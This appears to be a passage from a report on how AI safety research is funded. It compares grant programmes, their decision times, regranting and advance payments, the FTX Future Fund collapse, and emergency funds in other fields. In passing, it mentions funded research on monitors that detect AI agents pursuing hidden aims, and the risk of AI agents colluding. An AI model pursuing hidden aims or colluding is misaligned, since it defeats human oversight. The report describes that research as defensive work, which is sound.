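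The fund pays for independent research on advanced AI models, including outside tests of what they can do, so AI companies were helping to pay for scrutiny of their own products. This makes the choice of administrator important. At first the Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, managed the fund. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then.

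This kept the programme alive, but it removed the organisation that stood between the companies and the grantees. The Frontier Model Forum may well have run a fair process. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a rigorous review of the proposals, but doesn't name the reviewers or explain what influence the member companies had. An industry association in that position has more reason than most funders to publish both.

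The first round of research grants began in April 2024, six months after the fund's creation, and the Forum published an update on the grantmaking in November. Around the same time, the fund called for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. It received over 100, and in December 2025 the Forum named the 11 grantees. They had received more than $5 million in total, an average of roughly $455,000 each. Apollo Research, for instance, received a grant to build monitors that detect AI agents pursuing hidden aims, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

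About a year passed between the calls and that announcement. The decisions took less than the full year, because the announcement describes money that grantees had already received, and the Forum had published a post about grants on biological risks in June. Without dates for individual awards, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from reviewing, paperwork or waiting to announce everything together. Meridian's closure in the middle of that year is unlikely to have helped, although the Forum doesn't blame it for any delay.

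Manifund's impression that the fund is winding down is probably right. The second group of grantees received about half of the original sum, and the first round and administration must have used a good part of the rest. The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in safety and security research. It has not announced that the fund is closing, but it mentions no new contributions in its account of the fund.

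Some of the backers have stayed in the field. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI later joined the Alignment Project, and Schmidt Sciences supports all three programmes in the table. When one joint programme ends, its money may have moved to another.

### The multi-agent safety call

The 2026 call concerns AI agents that act for different people or companies and deal with one another. Even if each agent is safe when tested alone, a group of them could collude, get into conflicts or spread a security failure. The call offers grants of up to $300,000 for exploratory work and between $300,000 and $1 million for larger projects, lasting one or two years. Its $10 million would cover ten grants of $1 million or 33 of $300,000.

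The funders behind the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* probably pay for projects separately rather than from a single pot. The terms in the foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* allow "the specific party or parties funding your project" to add their own conditions to an award, and one of the spending rules applies only to projects that Schmidt Sciences funds. Separate payment is a fairly safe inference, but neither page states it outright or gives each funder's share.

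If each funder chooses for itself, a proposal needs only one keen supporter, as on Lightcone Commons. But applicants have to write a budget before they know whose rules will apply. Schmidt limits indirect costs, such as administration and rent, to 10%, or $100,000 of a $1 million award. A university that normally charges more must either accept Schmidt's limit from the start or risk reworking the budget after it wins.

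Schmidt, which manages the call, also prefers to pay for large projects one year at a time, with later payments depending on progress. This lets it stop funding a project that isn't working. Some universities can't advertise a two-year post until they have two years of money, so Schmidt will pay in advance if a university can show that it has such a rule.

Institutions outside the United States may wait longer for their money. Schmidt must check that they qualify for charitable funding under American law, and a new check can take up to 90 days. A foreign university selected in November might therefore receive nothing until February, even if it answers every question promptly. Since Schmidt pays for the checks, it could start one for every foreign finalist before choosing the winners. Some checks would prove unnecessary, but the successful projects could begin up to three months earlier.

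The call was issued before the summer, and applications closed on 8 August 2026. The funders promised decisions in the autumn. By 1 November, Manifund had found no announced awards from Schmidt's closed AI safety calls, though the funders still had time to meet their timetable.

### Proposals for international funds

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of meetings between senior scientists from China and Western countries. In a statement from Venice in September 2024, participants including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao called for a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds. States, philanthropists, companies and experts would support the funds, which would grow to a significant fraction of world spending on AI research and development.

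Besides basic safety research, the funds would pay for verification methods, which check a developer's claims about an AI system without exposing its secrets. One state might eventually use them to confirm that another was keeping an agreement.

If the world spent $100 billion a year on AI research and development, one percent would be $1 billion, nearly 28 times the money in the Alignment Project. The statement didn't settle who would hold such sums, who would choose the grants or how much each state would owe. No state appears to have paid into a fund of this kind.

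In September 2024, a United Nations advisory body also proposed a global fund for AI, with independent governance and public and private contributions. It was mainly meant to give poorer countries access to computing power, data and skills, so it would not fill the same gap.

The Alignment Project is a more modest model that already includes money from Britain, Canada and Australia. Canada's part in it suggests that reluctant governments could begin by joining a shared call for proposals and paying only their own researchers. They would then not have to give money to a foreign agency or explain at home why they are funding foreigners.

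National shares, where each country's money funds only its own researchers, make the selection worse. Suppose two countries each offer £5 million for projects costing £1 million, and reviewers find that seven of the ten best proposals come from the first country. A common pot would fund all ten. With separate shares, the first country can afford only five of its seven, and the second funds its three and spends its remaining £2 million on two proposals from outside the top ten. Losing two of the best ten is acceptable if one government would otherwise stay out and the programme would lose half its money.

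A state is unlikely to trust a verification method that only its rival has designed and tested, so verification research needs more than parallel national grants. Governments could fund only paired teams, one from each country, with each government paying for its own team. They would have to agree on the reviewers and on what the teams may share, but they could do that for a few pilot projects long before they agreed on who should run a global fund.

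## How long do grant decisions take, and what makes some faster?

Applicants who met the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) April 2026 deadline waited 161 days for the results, while BlueDot Impact decides on its small grants in about five days. SFF gives much larger sums, but that explains only part of the difference. If its evaluators each worked the official 30 hours, they spent a combined average of less than two hours on each application. Even if they worked three times that long, applications spent nearly all of the 161 days waiting for review. A funder can shorten this wait without reviewing applications less carefully.

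### Where the time goes

Funders usually publish only the time from application to decision. Applicants may also have to wait for a round to open and, after approval, for due diligence and payment.

The wait for the next funding round is easy to overlook, but it can be the longest wait in the process. If deadlines come every T months and the funder decides D months after each one, a person who becomes ready to apply on a random day waits an average of T/2 + D months for a decision, and at most T + D.

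| Timetable | Months between deadlines | Months from deadline to decision | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFF's main round, if it stays yearly | 12 | 5.3 | 11.3 | 17.3 |
| Lightcone Commons as announced in July 2026 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Lightcone Commons with monthly rounds | 1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

A reader commenting on *Lightcone Commons* made a similar calculation and called a wait of two to five months unfortunate. Oliver Habryka replied that later rounds would average about two months, and that monthly rounds would eventually bring decisions down to two or three weeks. According to Manifund, the second round already has a cutoff only three weeks before it closes. If Lightcone can repeat that every month, its average applicant will wait about five weeks. That is less than the six to eight weeks quoted by the Transformative AI Fund, which has no deadlines, so rounds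 cause long waits mainly when they are infrequent.

Writing the application adds hours or days, unless the funder asks for a second, longer proposal, as the UK's Alignment Project did. Due diligence and payment are harder to predict. Lightcone tells applicants to expect money within a month of the decision, or longer outside the United States. But the platform's rules give funders two months to send the money, so applicants could wait longer than they were told to expect.

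How a funder pays also matters to people without savings. In 2024, BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects* offered reimbursement, so researchers had to spend their own money first. BlueDot now pays a lump sum once the grantee submits a claim and passes any required checks.

Some applicants can't get past this stage. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries, including China and India. Habryka has found it nearly impossible to make grants in India or Russia. A reader in India suggested that Lightcone could pay for research there under an ordinary service contract, which Indian law treats differently from a foreign donation. Habryka thought this might be a lot easier and promised to look into it.

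### Decision times compared

The table draws on Manifund's November 2026 figures, the funders' own pages, and two applicants' reports. "Measured" means that a funder reports an average or that public dates show the interval.

| Programme | Grant size | Decision time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average | Measured |
| Falcon Fund (on Manifund) | Mostly $25,000–150,000 | About a week | Promised |
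| SFF speculation grants | From budgets of about $400,000–500,000 | A week at the earliest | Possible, not promised |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000–200,000 | 12 days on average | Measured |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | First response within 21 days | Promised |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000–200,000 | About 4 weeks | Promised |
| Transformative AI Fund | Typically $10,000–150,000 | 6–8 weeks | Promised |
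| Lightspeed Grants (2023) | Not published | 60 days | Promised |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | $275,000 in one case | About 10 weeks | Reported by an applicant |
| Coefficient Giving, two open calls | Varies | Within 3 months | Promised |
| SFF, an earlier round | $90,000 | About 5 months | Reported by an applicant |
| SFF main round, 2026 | $549,000 on average | 161 days | Measured |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI call | Not published | No awards announced after 168 days | Measured |
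| UK Systemic AI Safety fast grants | About 20 grants planned | 9 months from announcement to award | Planned |

Applicants may wait longer for a decision than funders' promised times suggest. After GTR's 21 days, an applicant may have only an invitation to a call, with the decision still to come. The Transformative AI Fund says on its form that responses are taking longer than usual. An average of five days can also include a few awkward cases that take a month.

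Grant size doesn't explain very well why some funders decide faster than others. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* reports $5.3 million across 84 grants, or about $63,000 each, with decisions in about two weeks. An SFF applicant waited five months for a $90,000 grant. The applicant had asked for up to $1.2 million, which takes more thought to assess, but also recalled that SFF used to decide in two or three months and blamed the delay on changes to its process.

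Besides the multi-agent call, two Schmidt Sciences calls on AI safety closed in 2026, one on trustworthy AI (17 May) and one on interpretability, the study of how models work internally (26 May). Schmidt promised summer decisions on both but had announced no awards from either by 1 November, though some applicants may have heard privately. The head of the programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July and Schmidt named no successor on its site, which may explain part of the delay.

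The word "fast" is harder to justify for the British programme. In *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) announced on 22 May that researchers could soon apply for money to study the systems and infrastructure in which AI operates. It opened applications in October, with the first awards planned for February 2025. The institute planned to make decisions about two months after the November deadline, which is respectable for a government, but a researcher who read the announcement in May had to wait almost five months to apply.

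### What makes a decision fast

The most obvious reason some decisions are faster is that the grants are small. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* lists $4.3 million across 1,362 grants, an average of about $3,200, although the limit is $20,000. Suppose an extra day of checking costs $400 and prevents 5% of a grant from being wasted. It would save $160 on a $3,200 grant, but more than $27,000 on SFF's average grant of $549,000. On these assumptions, the extra day is worthwhile only for grants above $8,000, so BlueDot is right to check most of its grants quickly.

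Decision time also depends on how many people must respond. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes a careful process in which one investigator assesses the application and scores it from −5 to +5, then other fund managers add their scores. A grant needs an average above a threshold of about 2.5 to 3, after which other reviewers carry out due diligence.

Suppose each reviewer takes four days on average to respond, with response times following an exponential distribution, so most replies are quick and a few are very slow. If five reviewers must all respond, the average wait for the last one is 4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about nine days. If any of the five can approve the grant alone, and all of them would, the first approval comes in less than a day on average. But this rule also lets through the largest number of harmful projects in Sah and Stiglitz's model,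 so it is sometimes worth requiring two reviewers to respond, which takes an average of two days longer than requiring one.

BlueDot also has its budget in advance, so it doesn't have to ask a donor about each $3,000 grant. Its chief executive says it has raised $71 million in total. A fund that looks for a donor only after finding a good project has to persuade two sets of people, one after the other.

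Finally, grants go out faster when an existing organisation can send the money. When the researcher Leo Gao wanted to give small grants, Manifund agreed to handle the logistics and he launched his programme the same day. He soon made ten grants of $10,000. Lightcone offers funders a nonprofit for charitable grants and a company that can sign contracts with other recipients. A new donor would probably need months to set up both before making a grant.

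BlueDot has kept most of its speed while growing. In 2024 it aimed to answer within two working days, but only people on its current courses could apply. It has since opened the programme to others and raised the limit on a grant, first to $10,000 and then to $20,000. Between 15 October and 1 November 2026 it added 104 rapid grants worth $468,000, about six a day. Answers now take five days on average, which seems a small slowdown for that much growth.

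### Paying now and settling later

A slow round can still support urgent projects if someone advances the money. On Lightcone Commons, a funder can give a budget to a direct grantor, who decides alone and makes grants immediately. If the grantor pays a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project goes back into the grantor's budget.

| Next round allocates | Project receives from the round | Grantor's budget gets back | Project's total |
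|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $40,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |

A project that does well in the round receives the same total as it would have without the advance, but gets part of it months earlier. Total spending rises only when a project's award in the round would have been smaller than its advance. Lightcone encourages funders to refill part of the grantor's budget even for a project that only just missed, and to give bigger budgets to grantors whose choices turned out well.

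This lets a grantor reuse a modest budget. If 80% of the money comes back each round and the grantor pays it all out again, $100,000 supports $100,000 in the first round, $80,000 in the second, $64,000 in the third and so on. The total approaches $500,000, of which the rounds would have paid $400,000 anyway. With monthly rounds the money comes back sooner, but applicants have less need of an advance.

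Before an advance goes out, the funder can choose to review it personally, have Lightcone's staff work through a short checklist, or skip checks entirely. Lightcone hopes to eventually get most successful applicants at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying. It limited direct grants in the first round, so this timeline is still untested.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has run the older and much larger version, speculation grants. The fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025) describes about 40 direct grantors with roughly $20 million between them, up from $4 million at the start. Applicants fill in the same full form as for the main round, because "to get money faster, you have to provide more information, not less." If the main round later recommends more than the grantor paid, the project receives the difference. Otherwise it receives nothing further.

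SFF refills grantors' budgets by a different rule. In its example, Alice has $200,000 and grants $50,000 to an organisation, leaving her with $150,000. After the next round, SFF values her grant using the evaluators' value curves, excluding Alice's own if she is an evaluator. On a scale where the best dollar in the round counts as $1, her grant is worth $33,000. Jaan Tallinn then decides how much to add to all the grantors' budgets combined. If he chooses three times the total value of their grants, Alice gets 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, which raises her budget to $249,000.

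If the evaluators had valued her grant at 10,000, she would have got $30,000 back and her budget would have fallen to $180,000. She would have broken even at a value of about 16,700, a third of what she spent. Alice is also competing with the other grantors, because Tallinn fixes the total. If everyone's grants had been twice as valuable and he had put in the same amount, nobody's budget would have grown faster.

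Unlike the basic Lightcone refill, this gives successful grantors more to spend. It also rewards them for guessing what the evaluators will like. Alice can back a project she expects the evaluators to reject, but she will have less money for the next one. Lightcone's basic rule has a milder form of the same problem.

Speculation grants have no guaranteed timetable. A grantor can approve one within a week or wait until 14 days after the round's deadline to compare all the applicants, and paperwork can add further delay. Since a speculation grant also guarantees a place in the round, many of those that SFF approved in April and May 2026, around the deadline, probably served more to secure that place than to provide emergency money. Still, a project approved by 6 May knew about that part of its funding 147 days before the main results.

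According to *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*, SFF did not announce the programme on the Effective Altruism Forum until numerous organisations had emailed to ask for quick funding. An applicant who didn't know about the programme would have assumed that SFF couldn't provide funding quickly.

Lightspeed Grants, a predecessor of Lightcone Commons, combined the two approaches in 2023 and promised decisions within 60 days. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* also offered immediate "venture grants" to applicants who explained why they couldn't wait. Direct grantors at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) could make these from their existing budgets. The programme received around 600 requests, and SFF later reported recommending $9.62 million in grants.

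### Manifund's regrantors

Manifund calls its direct grantors regrantors, and their decision to pay is final, whereas a direct grantor's payment at SFF is an advance on a later decision. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 22 regrantors, who have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects. From April 2025 to June 2026, they spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget on 146 grants, an average of about $14,000 each.

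Ten of those 146 grants were for $50,000 or more and made up about 42% of the money. The other 136 averaged around $8,500. Some grants were for needs too urgent for a five-month round, such as $600 to present a poster at a conference in Tokyo. Others kept organisations going. Apart Research, whose funding was due to end in June 2025, raised $115,000 from four regrantors that month, and a single regrantor gave Lyptus Research, a young research group in Sydney, $150,000 in bridge funding in April 2026.

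Several regrantors can also build up a larger sum without a committee. In February 2026, five of them gave $365,000 to Forethought, which studies how to manage the arrival of very capable AI. The AI researcher Neel Nanda gave $200,000 of this, and the others decided separately. Each posted any reasons publicly, so later donors could read why several people had said yes. Such pages show far fewer reasons for saying no, since a regrantor who isn't interested can pass without explaining why.

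Fast decisions don't guarantee that a fund will give out much money. The Falcon Fund, led by a Manifund regrantor, promises answers in about a week and has $500,000 to give. In its first five months, it gave $140,000 in five grants.

### grantmaking.ai's open round

In July 2026, grantmaking.ai tried to fund strangers as quickly as people the regrantors know, through an open round with $1 million from one donor, Anton Makiievskyi. The launch post, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, set a priority deadline of 13 July and promised decisions by 28 July. Three Manifund regrantors were the first reviewers, and Manifund handled the payments. The organisers reserved $100,000 as grant budgets for the people who wrote the best public comments, so outsiders could earn a say in what got funded.

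Of the 581 projects that applied, 33 received money. Manifund reports that the organisers screened out 143 and reviewers endorsed 91. If three people had equally divided the 438 projects left after screening, each would have had 146 to read in 15 days, or about ten a day. That is possible for short applications but leaves little time to call references.

If all 33 winners were among the 91 projects that reviewers endorsed, another 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. Funding them at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost another $1.8 million. Reviewers evidently found projects faster than the round could fund them. They might have been pickier with a bigger budget, and an endorsement after a quick read is weak evidence of a project's quality, but a donor with $2 million to spare in August 2026 could have started with those unfunded projects.

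The organisers had hoped to keep giving about $1 million a month if the first round went well. In a retrospective on 14 August they wrote that they had "many ideas for the future" but needed time to decide on their plans, and by 1 November they had not announced a second round. The two-week decision time therefore did little to help anyone who missed the July deadline, since they had by then waited 111 days without a new one being announced.

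### What speed costs

Fast funders often check less, but evaluators at slower funders may also have to rely on rules of thumb. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated applications in three SFF rounds, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025) that he had to do so in 2024 and 2025 despite working well beyond the required hours.

When a funder pays early, it may learn of a reason not to fund the grantee only after the money is gone. On 3 October 2026, SFF withdrew a grant recommendation it had announced three days earlier, because it had since learned of public statements by the grantee that it found objectionable. The five-month round had not uncovered them. The funders cancelled the part of the grant that was still unpaid, but SFF had already paid the speculation grant.

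A fast funder can make more mistakes than a slow one and still do more good if delay would greatly reduce the value of the work. Suppose 80% of a slow fund's grants succeed and 70% of a fast fund's do, and the slow fund takes five months longer to decide. The slow fund does more good only if the delay reduces a successful project's value by less than an eighth (because 0.7/0.8 is 7/8). The loss may be smaller than that for a three-year research programme, but a study meant to inform a decision next month would lose all its value.

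A more serious drawback is the reliance on personal networks. Nanda wrote that he had asked Forethought to apply. The regrantor who supported Lyptus said his view of the group was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues." Two regrantors who gave to Lightcone Infrastructure disclosed connections to it. BlueDot accepts applications from anyone but says that people from its courses and the wider AI safety community are more likely to succeed.

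Knowing an applicant helps a grantmaker judge the application, and is often why a decision can take only a day. But it also means that a good researcher in a city with no AI safety scene will tend to wait longer or never apply. Publishing the reasons for grants and disclosing conflicts of interest help with favouritism, but they don't bring in applicants the grantmakers don't know. Open rounds do, but grantmakers then have several hundred applications to read.

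Fast funding also remains small. BlueDot and Manifund together expected to give about $19 million in 2026, around 1% of the total that Manifund lists for thirteen funders. The share rises to about 4% if we add SFF's entire speculation budget and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which also tries to move quickly but publishes no decision times. Some of that money is counted more than once.

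BlueDot's rapid grants average $3,200, so it would take 25 of them to pay one researcher $80,000 for a year. BlueDot has larger programmes for that purpose, and its *Grants* lists about four weeks for seed grants of up to $200,000. Nothing in the table offers an organisation several million dollars within a month.

### The FTX Future Fund

Manifund took its emphasis on speed partly from Fast Grants, which funded Covid-19 research, and partly from the FTX Future Fund. The Future Fund launched at the end of February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and other leaders of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. It planned to give at least $100 million that year to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety.

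The fund combined an open call and staff-led grants with a large regranting experiment that gave more than 100 people their own budgets. By the end of June it reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, roughly two a day. Regrantors made 168 of these, worth only about $31 million in total, while the fund's few full-time staff led 25, worth about $73 million.

In November 2022, FTX could not repay its customers. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

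Grantees still waiting for a payment had to replace it immediately, at the same time as everyone else in their position. Those who had already been paid could not be sure the money was safe to spend, because American bankruptcy law allows a failed company's estate to try to recover some of the payments it made before the collapse, including gifts. Effective Ventures, then the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, eventually agreed to return about $26.8 million, the amount its charities had received from FTX sources in 2022.

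The fund's speed didn't cause any of this, since a slow fund with the same donor would have failed in the same week. But in less than nine months, the fund had led many people to make plans that depended on one donor's money. Grantees needed to carry out due diligence on the funder, as funders routinely do on grantees.

A fund can reduce the risk to grantees by promising only money that its donors have already handed over. SFF pays most of its speculation grants from a donor-advised fund, so Tallinn has given the money away before a grantor offers it. This protects grantees if he changes his mind or loses his fortune, but it would protect them less well if a court found that the money had been stolen.

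The next large loss of funding could come from a fall in the value of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on his draft relayed a chatbot's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to AI, as the companies' employees certainly are. Another commenter suggested that safety funding might matter much less if AI stalled. That may be true for the field as a whole, but its organisations would still have salaries to pay, and a group that relies on a series of quick grants might have only weeks to find another funder.

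## What do fast and emergency funds in other fields show?

Epidemics, floods and wars have forced funders in other fields to work out how to pay people within days. Four of their funds set different conditions for releasing money. Their record suggests that the longest delays usually come before the decision, when a rule holds it up, or after it, when an intermediary holds the money.

| Fund | What starts the process | Who decides | Time |
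|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants | A scientist's application | A panel of 20 biomedical researchers | 48 hours promised; 48 hours to two weeks by the founders' account |
| Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (insurance) | Six numerical conditions | Donor governments divide the payout | 11 days from the trigger report to the allocation, then up to five months to pay it all |
| Central Emergency Response Fund | A request from UN officials in the affected country | The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator | In 2011, 44 working days for urgent money to move on from a UN agency to its partner |
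| Start Fund | An alert about a crisis | Local committees of aid agency staff | 72 hours promised, and usually kept by its own account |

### Fast Grants

In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, the chief executive of Stripe, agreed in a five-minute call to fund Covid-19 research faster than the US government was. Stiffman (2023), in *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist*, reports that they raised over $50 million, mostly from technology fortunes. The donors included Elon Musk, Jack Dorsey, Peter Thiel, and Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. By January 2022 they had given all of it to more than 260 projects, an average of about $190,000 each.

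Fast Grants opened about ten days after the founders had the idea. Cowen chaired the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that already ran another quick grant programme, so the legal and payment arrangements were in place. According to the founders' account, *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants*, published by a16z, the form took less than 30 minutes, and only scientists who ran their own research programmes and were already working on Covid-19 could apply. The founders expected a few hundred applications at most and got 4,000 in the first week.

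Fast Grants' twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, eventually handled more than 6,000 applications. The founders estimate that each reviewer worked perhaps 20 to 40 hours, or 400–800 hours in total, which is four to eight minutes per application. At least three reviewers read every winning application, but they didn't have to agree, because the founders wanted projects that one or two people felt strongly about. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 evaluators officially worked 360 hours on grants totaling a slightly larger sum, and their applicants waited 161 days. Fast Grants may have used more reviewing time, but not nearly enough to explain the difference in waiting times. It was faster mostly because it fit the work into a few days and accepted that some good applicants would lose out.

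The first grants went out within 48 hours and later rounds took two weeks, but some early applicants waited longer than 48 hours. Borthwick (2022) reports in *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* that the Toronto paediatrician Jonathan Maguire applied on 6 April 2020, heard on 16 April and had the money on 20 April. His ten-day wait for a decision was five times what was promised, but still far shorter than the 200 to 600 days that the founders cite for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

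Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* reports that the programme gave about $21 million to 127 projects within days. The money ran out with applications still coming in, and the programme stopped accepting them while Cowen looked for more donors. Scientists who became ready to apply during the pause could not benefit from the 48-hour promise.

Fast grants could not make other institutions move faster. The founders funded several American trials of existing drugs and were disappointed that very few took place, usually because university ethics boards and similar offices were slow to approve them.

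Government funders could also move quickly. *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding* describes a British government call that aimed to decide within 10 days of submission. Between March and June 2020 it drew about 650 applications and made 52 awards worth about £46 million, an average of almost £900,000 each. Expert panels met every week, and the pace put considerable strain on staff. Ten days was a target, and the average decision may have taken longer, but the call suggests that large grants can also be made quickly.

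### What the grantees' survey can't show

When the founders surveyed their grantees, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant sped it up by a few months. In their account for a16z, the founders concede that most of the 64% might have found the money eventually. Their best guess is that some quite important work happened about six months sooner, and they don't claim any effect on the timing of vaccines.

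The survey asked only winners, who have reason to be generous about their funder and had to guess what they would have done without it. A better test would compare them with applicants who narrowly missed. If 60% of the near-misses completed their projects within a year anyway, the 64% would look much too high. If only about a third did, it would look about right. Fast Grants had more than 5,700 unsuccessful applications and reviewers' scores to rank them by, so it had much of what it needed to form a comparison group.

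A business grant programme in Virginia shows how much recipients' own reports can differ from an estimate of what the grants changed. WTOP's *Did grants given to Fairfax Co. businesses during COVID actually help?* (2026) reports that Fairfax County gave almost $70 million to 5,482 businesses during the pandemic. Of the 721 that answered a survey, 96% said the money helped them survive. Researchers also estimated that about 3,100 of the funded businesses would have stayed open at the normal rate of closures. Just over 3,300 did, which is about 200 more. The real effect may be larger, since the estimate assumes there was no pandemic, but the survey result alone could not show how many businesses the grants saved.

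Brian Nosek of the Center for Open Science, which works on transparency in research, told Stiffman that efforts to improve science have generally been well intentioned but lacked good evidence that they worked. This is true of Fast Grants. It showed that a small team can choose and pay researchers in days, but estimates of how much difference the speed made still rest mostly on the founders' judgement. For instance, the saliva test it supported at Yale is an impressive result, but another funder might have paid for it a few months later.

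### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

The World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016 because donors had been slow to respond to Ebola in West Africa two years earlier. Part of the facility was insurance, for which investors bought bonds and received interest that donor governments helped pay for through premiums. If an outbreak met certain conditions, the investors lost some or all of their capital and the money went to the affected countries. Because investors stood to lose money, the conditions had to be indisputable, and an independent company, AIR Worldwide, checked whether they had been met.

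For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives these conditions, all of which had to hold:

- at least 250 cases in total
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- confirmed cases making up more than 20% of all cases
- more than one country with at least 20 deaths
- exponential growth in cases in the borrowing countries

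With a list like this, the payout has to wait until the last condition is met, so adding a condition can only delay it. Artemis, a news service for this kind of insurance, reported that Covid-19 passed the 12-week mark on 23 March 2020, by which time it had far exceeded the thresholds for cases and deaths. The growth test then took more than three weeks. AIR calculated growth from two weeks of data and published the result three days after the second week ended. The first period that qualified ran from 31 March to 13 April, and the report was dated 16 April.

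On 27 April the donors on the facility's steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, giving each between $1 million and $15 million. This was the most the insurance could pay for a coronavirus, although its total cover was $425 million. It could pay out all of the $150 million in one class of bonds and related contracts, but only a sixth of the $275 million in the other. All the money had reached the countries by 30 September, nine months after the outbreak began.

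Critics had warned about the delay. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in Covid-19 response* (2020) quotes Olga Jonas of Harvard, who thought that the triggers came "very late" and that the bank could have funded relief without such instruments. Bodo Ellmers of Global Policy Forum pointed out that a scheme meant to prevent pandemics would pay out only after one had begun.

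The World Bank says in its defence that the world's poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, 0.62% of the global total, when Covid-19 met the last of the conditions. This defence has some merit, since the epidemic reached many of these countries late. But countries that test few people also report few cases, and Artemis gives a figure of 35,195 for the same countries by 24 April, three days before the donors divided the money.

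Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums for the insurance, and the countries received almost twice that. The bank still let the insurance lapse in July 2020.

### Automatic triggers and human judgement

The facility also held cash that its steering body could release when it chose. It paid $61.4 million this way for two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the transfers took only days once approved. But approval could be slow. Most of the money, $50 million, came in 2019 for an outbreak that had begun in August 2018.

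An automatic trigger stops donors who are distracted, short of money or waiting for one another from holding up a payment they have already agreed to. But somebody must write the conditions years in advance, and a cautious drafter will add extra ones. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *The future of pandemic financing* concludes that the growth test's benefits did not justify the delay and complexity it added, and advises starting with simple triggers. The G20's *Operational Playbook* also blames complex triggers, along with requirements such as a declared emergency, for delaying pandemic money.

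A simple early trigger will sometimes release money for a false alarm. Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* describes this as the trade-off that the facility's designers faced, and argues that they should have accepted more false alarms. If one early alarm in four is real, and money spent on a false alarm achieves nothing, a fund spends $4 for every dollar that reaches a real emergency early. Paying early is then worthwhile if an early dollar does more than four times as much good as a late one. This is quite plausible for a new infection, since an outbreak that doubles every week is eight times larger after three weeks. A fund can also limit the waste by paying a small sum at the first alarm and the rest once the emergency is confirmed.

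### Where the UN's money waits

The Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) is a standing pool of money that UN agencies can draw on when a crisis starts. It provided almost $9.5 billion between 2006 and 2024. More than 130 states and observers have contributed voluntarily, as have companies, foundations and individuals. Donors don't reserve their money for particular crises. UN officials in the affected country send a request, and the Emergency Relief Coordinator, the UN's most senior humanitarian official, can approve payment from money already in the account.

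After the agencies have used the money, the UN's coordinators in each country report in detail what happened to it, including how much went to other organisations and when. These reports show delays in passing the money on that can't be seen from CERF's own payment dates.

UN agencies pass part of their CERF money to partners, such as local charities, government bodies and Red Cross societies. CERF found that in 2011 agencies took an average of 54.5 working days to pay a partner after CERF had paid them, down from 59.2 the year before. For rapid-response grants, which exist for sudden emergencies, the average fell from 54 working days to 44, which is still almost nine weeks.

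Those figures are old, and the agencies may well have improved since. Because of gaps in the data, CERF (2014) could calculate the timing for only 801 of the 938 payments to partners that agencies reported for 2012. A late payment also doesn't always mean late help. CERF (2012) explains that some agencies can't match a partner's payment to one donor's contribution and others work under annual agreements, so a partner may have started with other money.

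A UN audit, OIOS's *Audit of the management of the Central Emergency Response Fund* (2015), rated the fund's management "partially satisfactory" and made two important recommendations but no critical ones. Its summary doesn't measure how long partners wait for funds, so CERF's own figures are more useful on speed. An earlier risk assessment, discussed in CERF (2012), singled out the fund's heavy reliance on outside partners as a risk.

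AI safety funding also passes through intermediaries. A grant to a university goes through its finance and hiring offices, and some projects receive their money through another charity. A funder that records only the date of its own payment would miss any delay at these stages. It could measure the delay by asking each grantee to add one line to a report, giving the date when the researcher could first spend the money.

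### How the Start Fund checks agencies in advance

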